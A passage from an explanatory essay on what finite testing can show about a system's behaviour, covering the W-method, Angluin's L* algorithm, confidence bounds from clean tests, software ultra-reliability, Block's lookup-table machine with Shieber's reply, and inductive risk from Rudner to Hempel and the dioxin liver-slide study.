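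The formula comes from the construction, which combines nk pairs of a state and a next input with up to about k^(m − n) ways to continue with extra inputs and fewer than n identifying sequences. Multiplying these gives roughly n² × k^(m − n + 1) tests. The length of each test adds the third factor of n, provided that m − n is small compared with n. For the turnstile, the formula gives 16 with a limit of two states and 32 with a limit of three, while the tests above contain 8 and 22 inputs. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it describes only how fast the number of inputs grows.

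Doubling the size of the specification makes the tests at most about eight times as long if m − n stays the same, but each extra state the tester allows in the implementation multiplies the length by k.

Moore used combination locks to show how long such testing can take. Suppose the specification describes a box with ten keys that never opens, which takes only one state. The actual box opens if someone enters a secret eight-digit code. It needs eight states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to seven. There are 10^8 possible codes, which matches the formula's result for k = 10, n = 1 and m = 8. The box responds to a wrong code just as a box with no code would, so each failure rules out only the code tried. At two seconds per code, trying them all would take more than six years. Overlapping the codes in one long sequence would reduce the number of key presses,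 but each press can complete at most one new eight-digit sequence, so the tester would still need about a hundred million presses.

Knowing that a system is small guarantees that a complete finite test exists, but running that test may still take hundreds of millions of years. A lock with a sixteen-digit code, for example, has only sixteen states but 10^16 possible codes.

### Learning a machine from a teacher

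The W-method starts from a specification, but L*, an algorithm that the computer scientist Dana Angluin published in 1987, can work out a finite-state machine without one. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) describes the setting, in which a learner knows the possible inputs and can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular sequence belongs to the set it is trying to identify. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a guessed machine is right, and if the guess is wrong, the teacher supplies a sequence on which the machine fails.

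For the turnstile that locks on the fourth coin, the set contains the sequences that leave it unlocked. The learner first asks about short sequences, finds that the turnstile is unlocked after one or two coins and locked after a push, and guesses the ordinary two-state turnstile. The teacher rejects the guess and gives four coins in a row as the counterexample.

The learner now compares the results of inserting zero to four coins. The turnstile is unlocked after both two and three coins, but one more coin locks it only after three, so two and three coins must lead to different states. The learner therefore adds a column to its table for what happens after one more coin. One coin and two coins still look alike in the table, but adding a coin to each gives two and three coins, which the table now distinguishes. The learner therefore adds another column for what happens after two more coins.

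| Coins so far | Unlocked now? | After one more coin? | After two more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

The rows for no coins and four coins are the same, so the learner treats them as one state. The other rows all differ, so the next guess has four states, and the teacher accepts it. L* never needs more guesses than the machine has states, because each counterexample forces it to distinguish at least one more state. The number of membership queries grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of inputs and the length of the longest counterexample.

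This is consistent with the result for the combination lock because the teacher supplies the code. A learner who faces the eight-digit lock soon guesses that the box never opens, and the teacher has to reply with a sequence that contains the code. With membership queries alone, the learner would spend years trying codes, even if it knew that the box had eight states.

A tester can answer membership queries by resetting the box and entering the sequence. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a black box this way, because the answer covers every possible sequence. *Model Learning*, a survey by Vaandrager, reports that the most efficient learning algorithms in use still rely on a teacher of Angluin's kind, so practitioners need a substitute for equivalence queries. They can check each guess with a set of tests such as the W-method's and use any failure as the counterexample, but the result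 is certain only if the tester has a correct upper limit on the number of states. They can also try random sequences. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with learning from random samples, which yields a conclusion that is only probably and approximately correct.

### Where a limit on size could come from

The main objection to all these methods is that they depend on a limit on the number of states, which testing cannot establish. Tests can give a deterministic machine's minimum number of states but not its maximum, because by Moore's first result a larger machine could have produced the same record. For example, the five rows above prove that the faulty turnstile has at least four states, because four of the rows differ, but it could have more. A tester who raised the assumed limit one state at a time would eventually reach the true number and identify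 the machine in the limit, but would not know that this had happened. Vaandrager and Melse say that testers of a black box typically have no sensible way to keep the limit small, since each additional yes-or-no variable in the program can double the number of states.

The usual reply is that testers know things about a system besides its behaviour. Chow expected them to estimate m by human judgement, usually based on the design in front of them. The roles in his own application differed slightly from those above, because he tested a design on paper against an informal specification, and m was an upper bound on the number of states in the correct design, which nobody had written yet.

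He tried the method by hand on designs from three fields, assuming each time that the correct version had as many states as the design. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, about 400 tests revealed four wrong outputs and four wrong next states. For one module of a process control system, 48 tests revealed a subtle error that ordinary coverage tests could have missed. A telephone-switching module, which he simplified to eleven states and five inputs, needed 135 tests. He carefully checked only a few of these and found no errors. The errors he found in the other designs are errors however many states the correct version has, but passing every test shows that a design is correct only if the assumption holds.

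Design documents are a weaker source for the limit on the number of states than they appear, because they describe only the states the designers intended, and the limit has to hold even for a faulty implementation. A forgotten counter or a deliberate back door adds states that are missing from the documents. An engineer could look for these in the program or circuit, but the system would then no longer be a black box, and the engineer might do better to prove the program correct directly.

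Physical limits on memory are harder to dispute. A device with b bits of memory and nowhere else to store information has at most 2^b states, whatever its designers intended or a saboteur added. For the turnstile, the W-method needs 3 × 2^(m − 2) tests if the implementation may have m states, which gives the following numbers.

| Bits of memory | Maximum number of states | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
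| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 192 |
| 4 | 16 | 49,152 |
| 5 | 32 | about 3.2 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.4 × 10^19 |

At a million tests per second, testing a system with five bits of memory would take under an hour, and testing one with six bits would take more than 400,000 years. A better method would not help much, because the memory could hold a combination lock whose code is a sequence of coins and pushes. In a tutorial on Chow's theorem, Peleska (2008) likewise notes that hardware always makes the number of states finite, but that the limit is too large for any practical test of equivalence. The Manchester computer had about 165,000 bits. The physical reply therefore answers the claim that no finite test could exist even in principle, but it is almost no help in testing anything larger than a toy.

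### Replacing the limit with a different assumption

Vaandrager and Melse propose assuming that any extra states lie close to the expected ones, rather than assuming a limit on the number of states. The tester assumes that every state of the implementation can be reached by running one of the specification's access sequences and then at most a few arbitrary inputs. They prove that the W-method and several related methods are also complete under this assumption, without any additional tests.

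The six tests expose every fault in a turnstile whose states are all within one step of those reached by doing nothing or by inserting a coin. Such a turnstile can have up to five states. The tests miss the four-state turnstile that locks on the fourth coin, because its last state is two steps from those starting points. Some methods that use fewer tests don't offer the same guarantee. One produces five tests for the turnstile, which are complete for three states, but Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty five-state turnstile that passes all five. The W-method's six tests include the sequence coin, push, coin, push, which exposes the fault.

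The gain is much larger for real software. One model of the program that handles internet connections in the FreeBSD operating system has 55 states and 13 inputs. A fault that introduced one more yes-or-no variable might double the number of states to 110, and the test suite size given by the W-method's formula would then grow by a factor of 13^55, or about 10^61. If the tester assumes instead that all extra states lie within two steps, the factor is only 13^2 = 169, and the tests cover implementations with up to 9,309 states. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) has since proved a more general theorem that makes a similar assumption about distance and includes the original W-method as a special case.

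This assumption is reasonable for many accidental faults, such as a programmer forgetting to clear a variable after a sale. It fails for the combination lock, where most states lie many steps from the start. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour would probably build something like a lock.

Chow advised designing larger systems as a hierarchy of small machines and testing one machine at a time. He restricted the method to a program's control structure, meaning the order in which it carries out its operations, because very few real programs have data that a small finite-state machine can represent. A tester who follows this advice can get a proof for each part from a manageable number of tests, but must rely on the designers' claim that the parts affect each other only in the ways the design shows. For a system with a large memory and no such structure, the size of the memory guarantees that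 a complete test exists, but the test is too long to ever finish.

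## The case that passed tests give graded support

On the third view of finite testing, a long run of correct replies supports a claim about untested cases to some degree, even if the tester cannot complete the test, and we can often calculate that degree.

### The Turing test as evidence

One version of this view comes from the debate about a test that Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of getting this right after five minutes. James Moor took the test to provide evidence of thinking, whereas many readers have taken Turing to be defining intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly. *Rethinking Turing’s test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes Moor as saying that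 a machine that passed a rigorous test would give us "good inductive grounds" for attributing thinking to it. Moor thought we believe that other people think because this belief is part of a theory that explains what they do, and he saw no reason why we couldn't come to believe it of a computer in the same way. New evidence could change our minds, for example if we discovered that a person had been operating the machine by remote control.

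Proudfoot objects that Turing did not mean the test as an indirect way of finding out how a machine produces its replies. In a 1952 radio discussion, a colleague said that the rules did not allow anyone to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. This is a reason to doubt Moor's interpretation of Turing, but Moor's argument could be sound even if Turing never held it.

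Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, finds two inferences in Moor's position. The first generalises from a sample of sensible replies to a capacity to reply sensibly. The second goes from the behaviour to intelligence as its best explanation. Douglas Stalker thought the behaviour was better explained by the machine following a computational procedure. Someone who only wants to know how a system would behave can set that dispute aside, because they need only the first inference.

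Passing a Turing test once is weak evidence of intelligence, since an unintelligent machine might get through one conversation by luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the evidence gets stronger with longer sessions, more sessions and more skilled participants, and enough sessions can make the chance of passing by luck as small as we like.

Maguire and colleagues prove that no finite test can decide what function a box computes, but they also conclude that intelligence is testable, though not decidable. They compare the test to an examination. An examination never proves that a student understands the subject, because the student may have memorised the answers to exactly the questions that came up. But a pass can justify great confidence if there is no easier way to pass than to master the subject. For this to hold, students must not be able to predict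 the questions, the questions should cover many areas and require more than one technique, and the answers should depend on one another.

Maguire and colleagues admit that nobody can decide whether a given test is reliable. Chess, for example, looked like a hard test of intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997. They also connect the existence of reliably hard tests with P versus NP, the unsolved question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Their criteria help a tester choose questions but don't determine how much confidence a given number of correct answers justifies. A tester who chooses the questions at random can calculate that with elementary probability.

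### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the tester draws numbers for the decimal box independently and at random, and can recognise a wrong reply. The failure rate, p, is the probability that the box replies wrongly to a number drawn in this way. The box passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Failure rate | Chance of passing 300 tests in a row |
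|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.23% |
| 5% | about 1 in 5 million |

A clean run of 300 would be no surprise from a box that fails once in a thousand cases, but it would be very surprising from one that fails once in twenty. Statisticians often draw the line at a probability of 5 per cent. To find the failure rate that gives n clean tests exactly this probability, we solve

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

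Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

> p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 tests the bound is 1 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, so the rule gives the same answer for a box with a thousand inputs or infinitely many. It limits the share of cases that go wrong, not their number. A box that errs only on the number 12 will almost certainly pass, and its failure rate really is below 1 per cent.

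One failure would refute the claim that the box never errs, but it would change an estimate of the failure rate only modestly. If the box gets one of the 300 numbers wrong, a similar calculation puts the rate below about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent.

"95 per cent confidence" means that, whatever the box's true failure rate, the method has at most about a 5 per cent chance of producing an upper limit that is too low. It does not mean that this particular box has a 95 per cent probability of having a failure rate below 1 per cent. If all of a factory's boxes fail 2 per cent of the time, about one in 430 will still pass 300 tests, and the tester will wrongly conclude that each box that passes has a failure rate below 1 per cent. To work out the probability that a particular box's rate is below 1 per cent, the tester needs to know something about the boxes before testing them.

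### Predicting the next case and asserting a law

Statisticians call the probabilities that someone assigns before seeing the evidence a prior. Suppose the tester starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. The probability of n passes in a row is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). To find the probability that the next test will also be a pass, we divide the probability of n + 1 passes by the probability of n:

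> (n + 1)/(n + 2)

This formula, the rule of succession, goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. After 300 passes, it gives a probability of 301/302, or about 99.7 per cent, that the next test will pass.

The same method gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m tests will all be passes. For 300 more passes this is 301/601, or about one half. The probability shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the tester who is almost certain of the next reply gives zero probability to the claim that the box never fails. More passes would not change this, because a uniform prior over infinitely many failure rates gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero. The decimal box has finitely many inputs, so a tester could instead treat every possible number of faulty inputs, from 0 to 10^16, as equally likely. After passes on 300 different numbers, the probability that there are no faulty inputs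 would then be about 3 in 100 trillion.

Now suppose the tester initially gives a probability of one half to "it never fails" and spreads the other half evenly over the possible rates. A box that never fails is certain to pass 300 tests, while the average chance for the others is 1/301. The probability that the box never fails is therefore

> (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/301) = 301/302

The table compares these two priors with the prior from the ten-digit example. Under that prior, every possible box was equally likely, so each reply had an even chance of being right, regardless of the other replies.

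| Prediction after 300 passes | Uniform prior on the failure rate | Half on "never fails" | Every possible box equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next untested number passes | 99.7% | 99.999% | 50% |
| The next 300 untested numbers pass | 50% | 99.8% | about 5 × 10^−91 |
| The box never fails | 0 | 99.7% | effectively 0 |

The record is the same in all three columns, so the differences come entirely from the priors. The last column is consistent with the 3/n rule, which required no prior. If every possible box is equally likely, nearly all boxes have a failure rate very close to one half, and such a box has almost no chance of passing 300 random tests, so the rule would almost never mislead a tester who faced these boxes. A tester who did see 300 passes would have good reason to question that prior.

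The tests also contribute less to the figures in the middle column than they seem to. Compared with the uniform alternative, 300 passes multiply the odds that the box never fails by 301, whatever the starting odds. A tester who first gave that claim a probability of one in a million would now give it about 0.03 per cent. The factor of 301 comes almost entirely from ruling out boxes that fail often. Compared with a box that fails once in a million cases, 300 passes multiply the odds by only 1.0003. The tester in the middle column ends up almost certain that the box never fails because the prior gave a great deal of weight to a failure rate of exactly zero and hardly any to rates just above it.

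Random tests can therefore justify confidence about the next few cases under a wide range of priors, but they can justify confidence in a law only if the prior already gave that law a non-negligible probability. An engineer who knows that the box runs a ten-line program, for example, may reasonably think there is a fair chance that the program is entirely correct. That knowledge comes from outside the test, as do Chow's estimates of the number of states in a design.

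### Choosing among many rules

So far the tester has checked the box against one rule, fixed in advance. Often the tester does not know the rule and wants to work it out from the replies. The more rules the tester considers, the more likely it is that a wrong one will fit the record by coincidence. A standard result about the "probably approximately correct" learning that Valiant introduced gives a number of random examples that is enough to guard against this:

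> m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

- m is the number of examples, each an input drawn at random together with the box's reply.
- H is the hypothesis class, and |H| is the number of rules in it, which must be finite.
- ε (epsilon) is the highest error rate the tester will accept in the chosen rule.
- δ (delta) is the probability the tester will accept that the examples turn out to be misleading.

With at least this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε.

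The proof extends the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. A rule with an error rate above ε fits all m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and taking logarithms gives the formula. If H contains a single rule, ln|H| is zero. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the formula becomes m ≈ 3/ε, which is the 3/n rule.

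The following numbers are for an error rate of 1 per cent and δ = 0.05.

| Rules the tester considers | Number of rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 1 | 300 |
| "Add a fixed number and drop any seventeenth digit" | 10^16 | about 4,000 |
| Yes-or-no rules that a 1,000-bit program can express | at most 2^1,000 | about 70,000 |
| All yes-or-no rules for sixteen-digit numbers | 2^(10^16) | about 7 × 10^17 |

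Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules, a tester can consider vastly more rules with relatively few extra examples. In the second row, the formula gives 4,000 examples where a single query would do, because the only fact it uses about the class is its size, and it has to hold for any other 10^16 rules. In the last row, it gives about seventy times as many examples as there are inputs. A tester who rules nothing out in advance therefore gains nothing from it, which agrees with the pessimists' argument.

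The guarantee holds even if the box's true rule is not in H. A rule in H that fits the examples is still probably nearly right, and if no rule fits, the tester will find this out. In this respect the assumption is weaker than the W-method's limit on the number of states, which has to be true of the box. However, the tester must fix H before seeing the examples. Someone who thinks up "even, except for 12" after seeing the replies has to count as part of H every rule they would have thought up if the replies had been different.

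Random tests of one system also reveal less about the process that made it. For example, 300 clean tests of one box provide little evidence about the next box from the factory. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish between a fitted statistical model and the algorithm that produced it. A tester with enough spare data can easily measure how well the fitted model predicts. It is harder to measure how well the algorithm performs on average over all the data sets of a given size it might have received. A tester who can only run the algorithm and observe the results generally needs many times more data than it uses in one run. Assuming that small changes in the data make little difference to the algorithm's output does not help, except where the output hardly varies at all.

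### Very rare failures

To show that a failure rate is ten times lower, a tester needs ten times as many clean tests. For some systems, this makes it infeasible to show the required rate by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. They think this level is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to have many safety-critical systems.

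In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing such requirements would take. If software has a small, constant chance of failing on each input and receives many inputs per hour, its probability of running for t hours without a failure is very close to e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per hour. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 10^−9 per hour therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

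Butler and Finelli's own example is stricter, allowing a failure probability of 10^−9 over a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy of such a system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of the equipment rarely allows more than ten copies.

Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs per second, so faster testing would save little time.

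Testers can also repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from a program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as its programmers removed the first few bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and the last of them would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault.

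A more promising idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the teams may make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that for a highly reliable system no feasible test could show that the failures were independent. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, but a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

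A suitable prior would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Someone who starts with a probability of one half that the software never fails needs only a few hundred clean tests to be over 99 per cent sure that it meets any reliability requirement, however strict. But those tests barely distinguish software that never fails from software that fails once in a million runs, so nearly all the assurance about very low failure rates would come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, can demonstrate higher reliability than tests alone, but not enough to meet the strictest requirements.

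These results limit what testing can show only for claims of extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli apply their conclusion to failure rates below about 10^−7 per hour. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

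### Block's machine and Shieber's reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes every conversational test of up to an hour, but which he thought had no more intelligence than a toaster. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length and stored a sensible reply for each point in it. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation so far and returns the stored reply.

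Unlike the box that errs on 12, this machine has the disposition the tester is looking for, at least for an hour. Block objects that this disposition is not enough for intelligence. The machine also matters to a tester interested only in behaviour, because each reply is a separate entry in the table, so the replies the tester has seen would give no clue to the others.

Shieber accepts that such a machine is logically possible, but argues that a short test can rule it out if we accept a tiny probability of error and a very weak assumption about physics. He takes the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles it to disguise it, and asks which it was. If the structures differ, a sufficiently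 powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right k times in a row is one in 2^k, or about one in a million for twenty rounds.

Shieber treats conversations as the random questions. People sometimes give odd replies, so he doesn't require perfection. He counts a machine as having a general capacity if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. The judge draws k conversations at random and passes the machine if it replies sensibly in at least 75 per cent of them. By a standard inequality, a machine without the capacity passes with probability below e^(−k/16). The bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. For 300 conversations, Shieber prints 1 in 10^10, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million.

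The second part of Shieber's argument concerns storage. A table that covers half of all possible conversations roughly doubles in size with each bit of information added to the conversation. He estimates that the universe could store at most 10^184 bits if every region of the smallest physically meaningful size held one bit, and rounds this up to 10^200. Since 10^200 is about 2^670, conversations containing 670 bits outnumber the bits available. English text carries about one bit per character, because each letter is largely predictable from those before it. The table therefore becomes too large to store when conversations reach about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1,000, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

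Other calculations also show that the machine could not physically exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Drew McDermott's calculation that a table for 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries. As Proudfoot notes, Block conceded in 1995 that his machine is only logically possible.

Shieber's reply succeeds against the machine that Block described, and it makes better use of a physical limit on memory than the W-method could. For the turnstile, such a limit made a complete test possible, but the test was usually far too long to run because it had to prove every reply correct. Shieber wants to rule out only one way of producing the replies and needs only most of them to be sensible, so hundreds of short conversations are enough.

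Shieber's figures assume that the judge draws conversations uniformly and independently from all the possible ones, which real judges do not do. Shieber points out that a judge who adapts the questions to earlier replies can in theory do better than random sampling. But a judge can also do much worse. If judges always choose from a thousand familiar questions that don't depend on earlier replies, a lookup table with a thousand entries will pass. Shieber discusses a related case, the rigged demonstration, in which someone asks only what they know the machine can handle. An impressive transcript from such a demonstration is evidence only for someone who knows how the questioner chose the questions.

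Ruling out the giant table does not rule out every other unintelligent way of passing. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have a sensible conversation, and the program stores almost nothing. A tester can prevent this trick by isolating the machine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may be other physically possible ways of merely simulating intelligence. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence.

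Applied to dispositions, his argument gives the tester a reason to think that the machine's replies are connected, which the pessimists said the tester lacked. A machine that does well on enough random conversations cannot have stored each reply separately, so a more compact procedure must produce most of them. But that procedure can still have exceptions. A programmer could make the machine reply with nonsense whenever a conversation opens with one particular text of 670 characters. Storing that text would take less than a kilobyte, and a judge drawing conversations at random would have about one chance in 10^202 of finding it.

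## Inductive risk and what it implies for accepting a test result

However many tests a system has passed, it may behave differently in the next case, even without sabotage. Anyone who asserts that the system has a certain disposition therefore takes an inductive risk, a risk of being wrong.

People draw three conclusions from this objection, and a person can accept any one of them without the others. Some conclude that nobody knows how the system is disposed to behave. Others conclude that claims about behaviour are no less secure than other empirical claims, because physicists and doctors take the same kind of risk. A third group concludes that the amount of evidence a tester needs depends on how much harm an error would do.

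### Does anyone know the disposition?

The objection shows that the evidence leaves room for error. To conclude that nobody knows the disposition, a sceptic must add that we know something only when our evidence leaves no such room. By that standard, nobody knows that bread will nourish them tomorrow, and the tester doesn't even know what the box replied this morning, since the printer may have dropped a digit. Most epistemologists today reject this standard. They would say you can know that the corner shop sells milk, even though it might have closed down overnight. So the mere possibility of a wrong reply doesn't show that the tester lacks knowledge.

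A particular test result can still fall short of knowledge for more ordinary reasons. After 300 clean random tests, a tester with no other information can't claim to know that the box never errs, because a box that errs once in a thousand cases would probably have passed too. Even a very high probability may not be enough. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery is almost certain to lose, but many philosophers would deny that she knows this before the draw. A tester who has shown only that the box errs on fewer than one number in a million is in much the same position about its next reply. An engineer who has read the box's ten-line program and understands why it gives the right answers seems better placed, although she could be wrong too. So the sceptic may be right about a given test, but has to explain why the evidence from that test is weak.

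### Does a proof remove the risk?

The engineer might also try to prove from the program's text that every reply will be right. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare held that we could in principle deduce from the text everything that happens when a program runs. The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, denied that any such method could completely guarantee a program's performance. Mathematicians can prove theorems about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but a program in a computer's memory has physical effects, and Fetzer argued that we can learn about those only from experience. A proof about the even-number program does not establish that the machine running it behaves as the proof assumes, since someone may have wired a circuit badly.

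DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis questioned program verification before Fetzer did. They argued in 1979 that mathematicians check one another's proofs, whereas hardly anyone wants to read long and boring proofs about programs. Paulson (2025) recounts in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer largely set their arguments aside in favour of his own. But their point identifies another source of error, because the proof itself may contain an unnoticed mistake.

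Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, who had tested 27 versions of one program, replied to Fetzer in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*. They accused him of attacking a straw man, since verification researchers did not promise an absolute guarantee of what happens on the hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised one. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive, from relative verification, which isn't, and said that only the relative kind applies to physical systems.

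In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a review of the dispute, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) agreed with Fetzer that a theorem about a computer is strictly a theorem about a mathematical model of the computer. People who forget this commit what Barwise called the Fallacy of Identification. But every application of mathematics has the same gap. A surveyor who uses Euclid's geometry to calculate a field's area gets the right answer only if the field is flat enough. Barwise also reports a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who defended verification as a physical science that aims at accurate predictions. They argued that denying all relation between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart would make physical science impossible.

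Barwise concluded that we have no more reason to doubt a correct proof about a computer than any other theorem about a model, provided we have equally good evidence that the model fits. He thought models of computers are better than most in this respect, because people build computers and understand fairly well how they work.

Fetzer and these critics therefore agree that some risk remains. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, offers a counterexample that shows how few cases avoid this risk. If a specification is true whatever the program does, a one-step proof shows that any real program meets it, but the proof is certain only because the specification forbids nothing.

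Proofs that come from testing carry the same risk. Even someone who has tried every input to the decimal box is assuming that the records are correct and that nothing has worn out in the meantime, as well as making the assumptions about states and random elements that such tests always need. Any claim that rules out some behaviour of a physical system therefore carries this risk. The risk may be tiny, but the tester needs to know how large it is.

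Barwise's proviso also limits the second conclusion, that behavioural claims are no worse off than other empirical claims. They carry the same kind of risk, but not necessarily the same amount. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of a metal can expect the next to melt at the same temperature, because a well-tested theory explains why the samples are alike. A tester who has only the replies of a black box has no comparable theory of the box.

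### From James to Hempel

The third conclusion, that the evidence required depends on how serious an error would be, has a longer history. W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate aims. A person who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. James did not think this affected most scientific questions, because scientists can usually wait for more evidence without losing anything important, but an engineer with a deadline may not be able to wait.

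Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made no such exception for science. He thought that earlier arguments for his conclusion were too weak. It is true, for example, that scientists use their values to choose which problems to study, but an opponent can reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Rudner's own argument concerns a step that he thought nobody could place outside science:

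1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious, in ethical terms, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements in their work as scientists.

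Rudner compared two hypotheses from quality control, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would want much stronger evidence about the drug. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

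He pointed out that statisticians make this kind of choice whenever they pick a significance level. According to a textbook he quoted, the usual levels were 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent, and none had a rigorous theoretical justification. After 300 clean tests, these levels give upper limits on the failure rate of 1, 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, so the limit a tester reports depends on how often she is willing to let the method be wrong.

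Rudner claimed that any adequate account of scientific method has to include an ethical judgement about whether to accept a hypothesis, and that scientists would become more objective by stating this judgement precisely than by ignoring it. He did not claim that scientists consciously think about ethics when they accept a hypothesis.

Carl Hempel named inductive risk in a 1965 essay, according to Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Hempel agreed with the traditional view that value judgements cannot support a hypothesis. An engineer's hope that the box is sound is not evidence that it is. But he thought that a rule for accepting hypotheses needs values, because it can lead to four outcomes and someone has to judge how good or bad each one is.

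| | The box is sound | The box is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The tester accepts it | A sound box goes into use | A faulty box goes into use |
| The tester rejects it | A sound box goes to waste | A faulty box stays out of use |

A tester who demands more clean tests will accept fewer faulty boxes but reject more boxes that are good enough to use. Hempel realised that values are harder to assign to these outcomes when no particular action depends on the hypothesis. He suggested that scientists then judge the outcomes by the aims of science itself, such as a reliable and extensive body of knowledge.

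### Reading the rat livers

Hempel considered inductive risk only at the moment when someone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists also take inductive risks much earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. The researchers gave each rat one of three daily doses for two years, then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results for the female rats, 50 at each dose.

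Pathologists read the same slides again in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. Each time they counted a different number of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification designed to make such judgements clearer, but they still disagreed and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this reading.

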